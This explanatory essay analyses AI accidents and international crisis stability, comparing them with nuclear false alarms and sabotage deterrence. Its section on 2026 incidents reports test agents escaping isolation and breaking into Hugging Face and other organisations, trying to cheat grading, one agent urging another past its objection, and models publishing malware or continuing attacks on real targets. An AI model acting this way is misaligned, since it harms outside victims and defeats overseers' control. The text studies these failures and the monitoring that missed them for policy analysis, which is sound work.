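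How much rivalry matters depends largely on whether extra time would make AI safer. If a rushed project has a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and a patient one has a 5 per cent chance, most of the danger comes from the rush. If the figures are 90 and 85 per cent, because nobody knows how to make the system safe, rivalry mainly affects how soon the catastrophe happens. Even then, a developer without competitors could more easily choose not to build the system. Gan assumes in the model that extra time helps a great deal.

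### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of organisations that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security weaknesses and had reduced their usual safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got out of the isolated test environment and, from 10 July, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

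The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93 per cent had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Many agents already had the right answer but carried on for days because they had misjudged how OpenAI would grade it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Some agents refused to take part.

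OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. That decision let the failure continue, whereas Soviet officers who similarly doubted a missile warning in 1983 made a mistaken launch less likely.

The launch threshold can also apply to the decision to stop a test. *C* becomes the loss from stopping a test needlessly, and *D* the harm from letting a dangerous test continue. If *D* is 99 times *C*, staff should stop when the chance of real trouble passes 1 per cent. Competition raises that threshold by increasing *C*. If *C* rose twentyfold and *D* stayed the same, the threshold would be about 17 per cent.

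After the intrusion, OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. An automatic shutdown would be far less dangerous than an automatic missile launch, because staff can restart a test.

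OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, starting in April. The test machines had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, but the models were told in their instructions that there was none. As a result, they treated real companies as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, a model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data.

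Another Anthropic model published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing it would be a real attack if the internet were real, but it then concluded that the environment was simulated, partly because the date was in 2026. In November 1979, by contrast, American officers faced a simulated attack that looked real.

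The oldest of the three models kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic thinks this may mean that more advanced models respond better, but warns that three incidents that were not controlled experiments cannot establish this. OpenAI has described another case, in which one of its models took two unauthorised actions during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

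Neither company blames competition for the intrusions, though a company has little reason to admit that it rushed. A developer with no rivals could have made the same mistakes. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. If OpenAI had been running its existing monitoring system on these tests, the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Better relations between the United States and China could hardly have made as much difference as these measures.

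The intrusions are therefore a reason to give malfunctions more weight in AI accidents than in nuclear false alarms. They are weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the models were pursuing test results and people could still stop them.

### The same intrusion in a rival's network

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, investigators there would have seen a large operation that spread widely within two or three days, with some intruders searching for passwords while others looked for new weaknesses. It would have looked like the work of an intelligence agency. The best evidence that it was an accident would have been the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI held.

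| | OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Anthropic's models and three organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began | 10–11 July | April, in the earliest case |
| Victim noticed | Disclosed an intrusion on 16 July | The two that Anthropic reached had not noticed |
| Developer knew | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer told the victim | By 21 July | 27 July, with one organisation still not reached |

Even the developer needed about ten days to work out that its models had broken into Hugging Face. If Chinese officials had called Washington during that time, American officials could only have said that they knew nothing about an intrusion. This would have been true, but they would have said the same thing to hide a secret operation.

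An apology would not have proved that the intrusion was an accident either. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 per cent of such intrusions are accidents. A government apologises for 90 per cent of its accidents, but also falsely claims that 30 per cent of its deliberate intrusions were accidents. An apology then raises the chance that the intrusion was an accident from 5 per cent to only about 14 per cent. If the government also hands over detailed records, which it could fake convincingly in only 3 per cent of deliberate cases, the chance rises to about 61 per cent. But a rival would learn from those records what the AI can do and which weaknesses it found.

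Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face defended itself with a model from the Chinese company Z.ai after the guardrails on another developer's model interfered. An investigator who found both American and Chinese AI in the victim's network would need time to work out which was the intruder.

A government usually has that time. After American officials discovered in December 2020 that Russian spies had been inside government networks for months, the United States took until April 2021 to respond with sanctions and expulsions. Waiting is much more dangerous if the intruder may be about to disable a missile-warning or command system.

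A crisis can also make an unrelated intrusion look like part of an attack. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two California teenagers and a young Israeli. Officials had time to find this out because the hackers had not disabled anything the forces urgently needed.

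### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. The idea of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. In their scheme, if a state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, attack power supplies or data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to try. The paper argues that states already have the means and motive for sabotage, and that governments should make the situation more stable by clarifying the steps of escalation and keeping data centres away from cities.

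The proposal is attractive because the threat might stop a reckless project before it produced a system that nobody could control. But unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack, this approach requires action before the dangerous system exists, so someone has to decide when a rival's project has come too close.

The launch threshold also applies to that decision. Let *p* be the chance that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead, *C* the harm from sabotaging its project needlessly and *D* the extra harm from waiting. Leaders who expect the winner to dominate the world will think *D* is enormous, and they may think a covert cyberattack would do little harm. If they put *D* at nine times *C*, they will act once *p* passes 10 per cent. For a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country, *C* might be nine times *D*, and they would wait until *p* passed 90 per cent. Leaders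 are therefore most likely to act on weak evidence when the sabotage is covert, so mistakes are likely to be more common there, though each does less damage.

Governments would also have trouble estimating *p*. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A state that feared sabotage would have reason to hide its project or spread it across many sites, which would make *p* even harder to estimate. It would also have reason to rush through the stage when sabotage could stop the project.

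Threats of sabotage would also make ordinary malfunctions look suspicious. On 4 July 2026, OpenAI's agents overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. If China had been threatening to sabotage American AI projects, officials in Washington might reasonably have suspected an attack timed for Independence Day. If the agents had also escaped into a Chinese AI company's systems, Chinese officials could have taken the intrusion for the first step of an American sabotage campaign.

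Critics doubt that the threat would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), argued that states could not track a rival's progress well enough or be confident that sabotage would stop it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the proposal needed clearer and earlier red lines. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless". They add that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to strike. But they think leaders might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

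Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence does not need perfectly clear thresholds. The Cold War partly supports them, because neither superpower ever specified exactly what would make it use nuclear weapons. But each could count most of the other's missiles, and a nuclear explosion would have been unmistakable. States can't count a rival's means of sabotage in the same way, and an act of sabotage can be mistaken for something else.

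Training a leading model takes weeks or months, so governments would normally have much longer to check their evidence than a president facing a missile warning. Deterrence by sabotage would become a hair trigger only if AI began to improve so fast that a few days' delay could be decisive. A more immediate problem is that regular covert sabotage would make it harder to believe that any intrusion or failure was an accident. A cyberattack meant to prevent an AI accident could also cause one by disabling the safeguards that contain a dangerous system.

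### The US-China channel for AI incidents

President Trump and President Xi agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese text uses the same words with "AI" instead of "SI". The difference is probably only in vocabulary, because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". Both governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to continue in November.

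The announcements left most of the practical questions open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other. An escaped test agent seems an obvious case, but the channel might also cover stolen models, errors in military systems, or accidents that have not yet crossed a border.

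In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the channel would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

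Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. His remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) do not mention the incident channel, and it is unclear whether the channel is working yet. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries have also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

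People have compared the channel to the teleprinter hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, letters between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were going to investigate, so that Soviet leaders would not think the United States was joining the Six-Day War.

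Later agreements were more specific. One in 1971 required each superpower to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. Another in 1988 required at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches.

| Measure | When it applies | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of AI testing methods | Before a model's release | The fault |
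| Missile launch notifications | At least a day before a launch | The belief that a launch is an attack |
| 1963 hotline | During a crisis | Belief, before leaders respond |
| AI incident channel | After one side discovers an incident | Belief, and possibly the spread of the harm |
| Human involvement in military decisions | When commanders consider using force | The response |

Launch notifications work because a government knows when it will test a missile. AI developers can't announce an accident in advance, but they could announce their riskiest tests, with enough technical detail for a victim to recognise the agents if they escaped. Companies would probably resist, because the same details could help a rival study or imitate their systems.

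A government can use the incident channel to report only what it knows. In July 2026 the channel would have been useless for the first ten days, because OpenAI did not yet know that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Soviet and American governments owned the missiles they reported on, whereas private companies run most of the leading AI systems. Rules that make companies report incidents quickly to their governments may matter as much as the channel between Washington and Beijing.

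A hotline also depends on both sides using it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. India did not use its hotline to Pakistan when it accidentally launched a missile in 2022. The AI channel would be more reliable with named officials, regular practice and an agreed list of incidents that each side must report.

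When an AI system is itself causing harm, an alert could both correct a mistaken belief and help the other country protect itself. A warning that an escaped system was trying to enter its networks could give that country time to disconnect the most important ones.

Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so even rivals have a reason to share ways of preventing it. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described would be a modest step in the same direction. It could prevent some accidents, but some of the methods could also help a rival build more capable systems.
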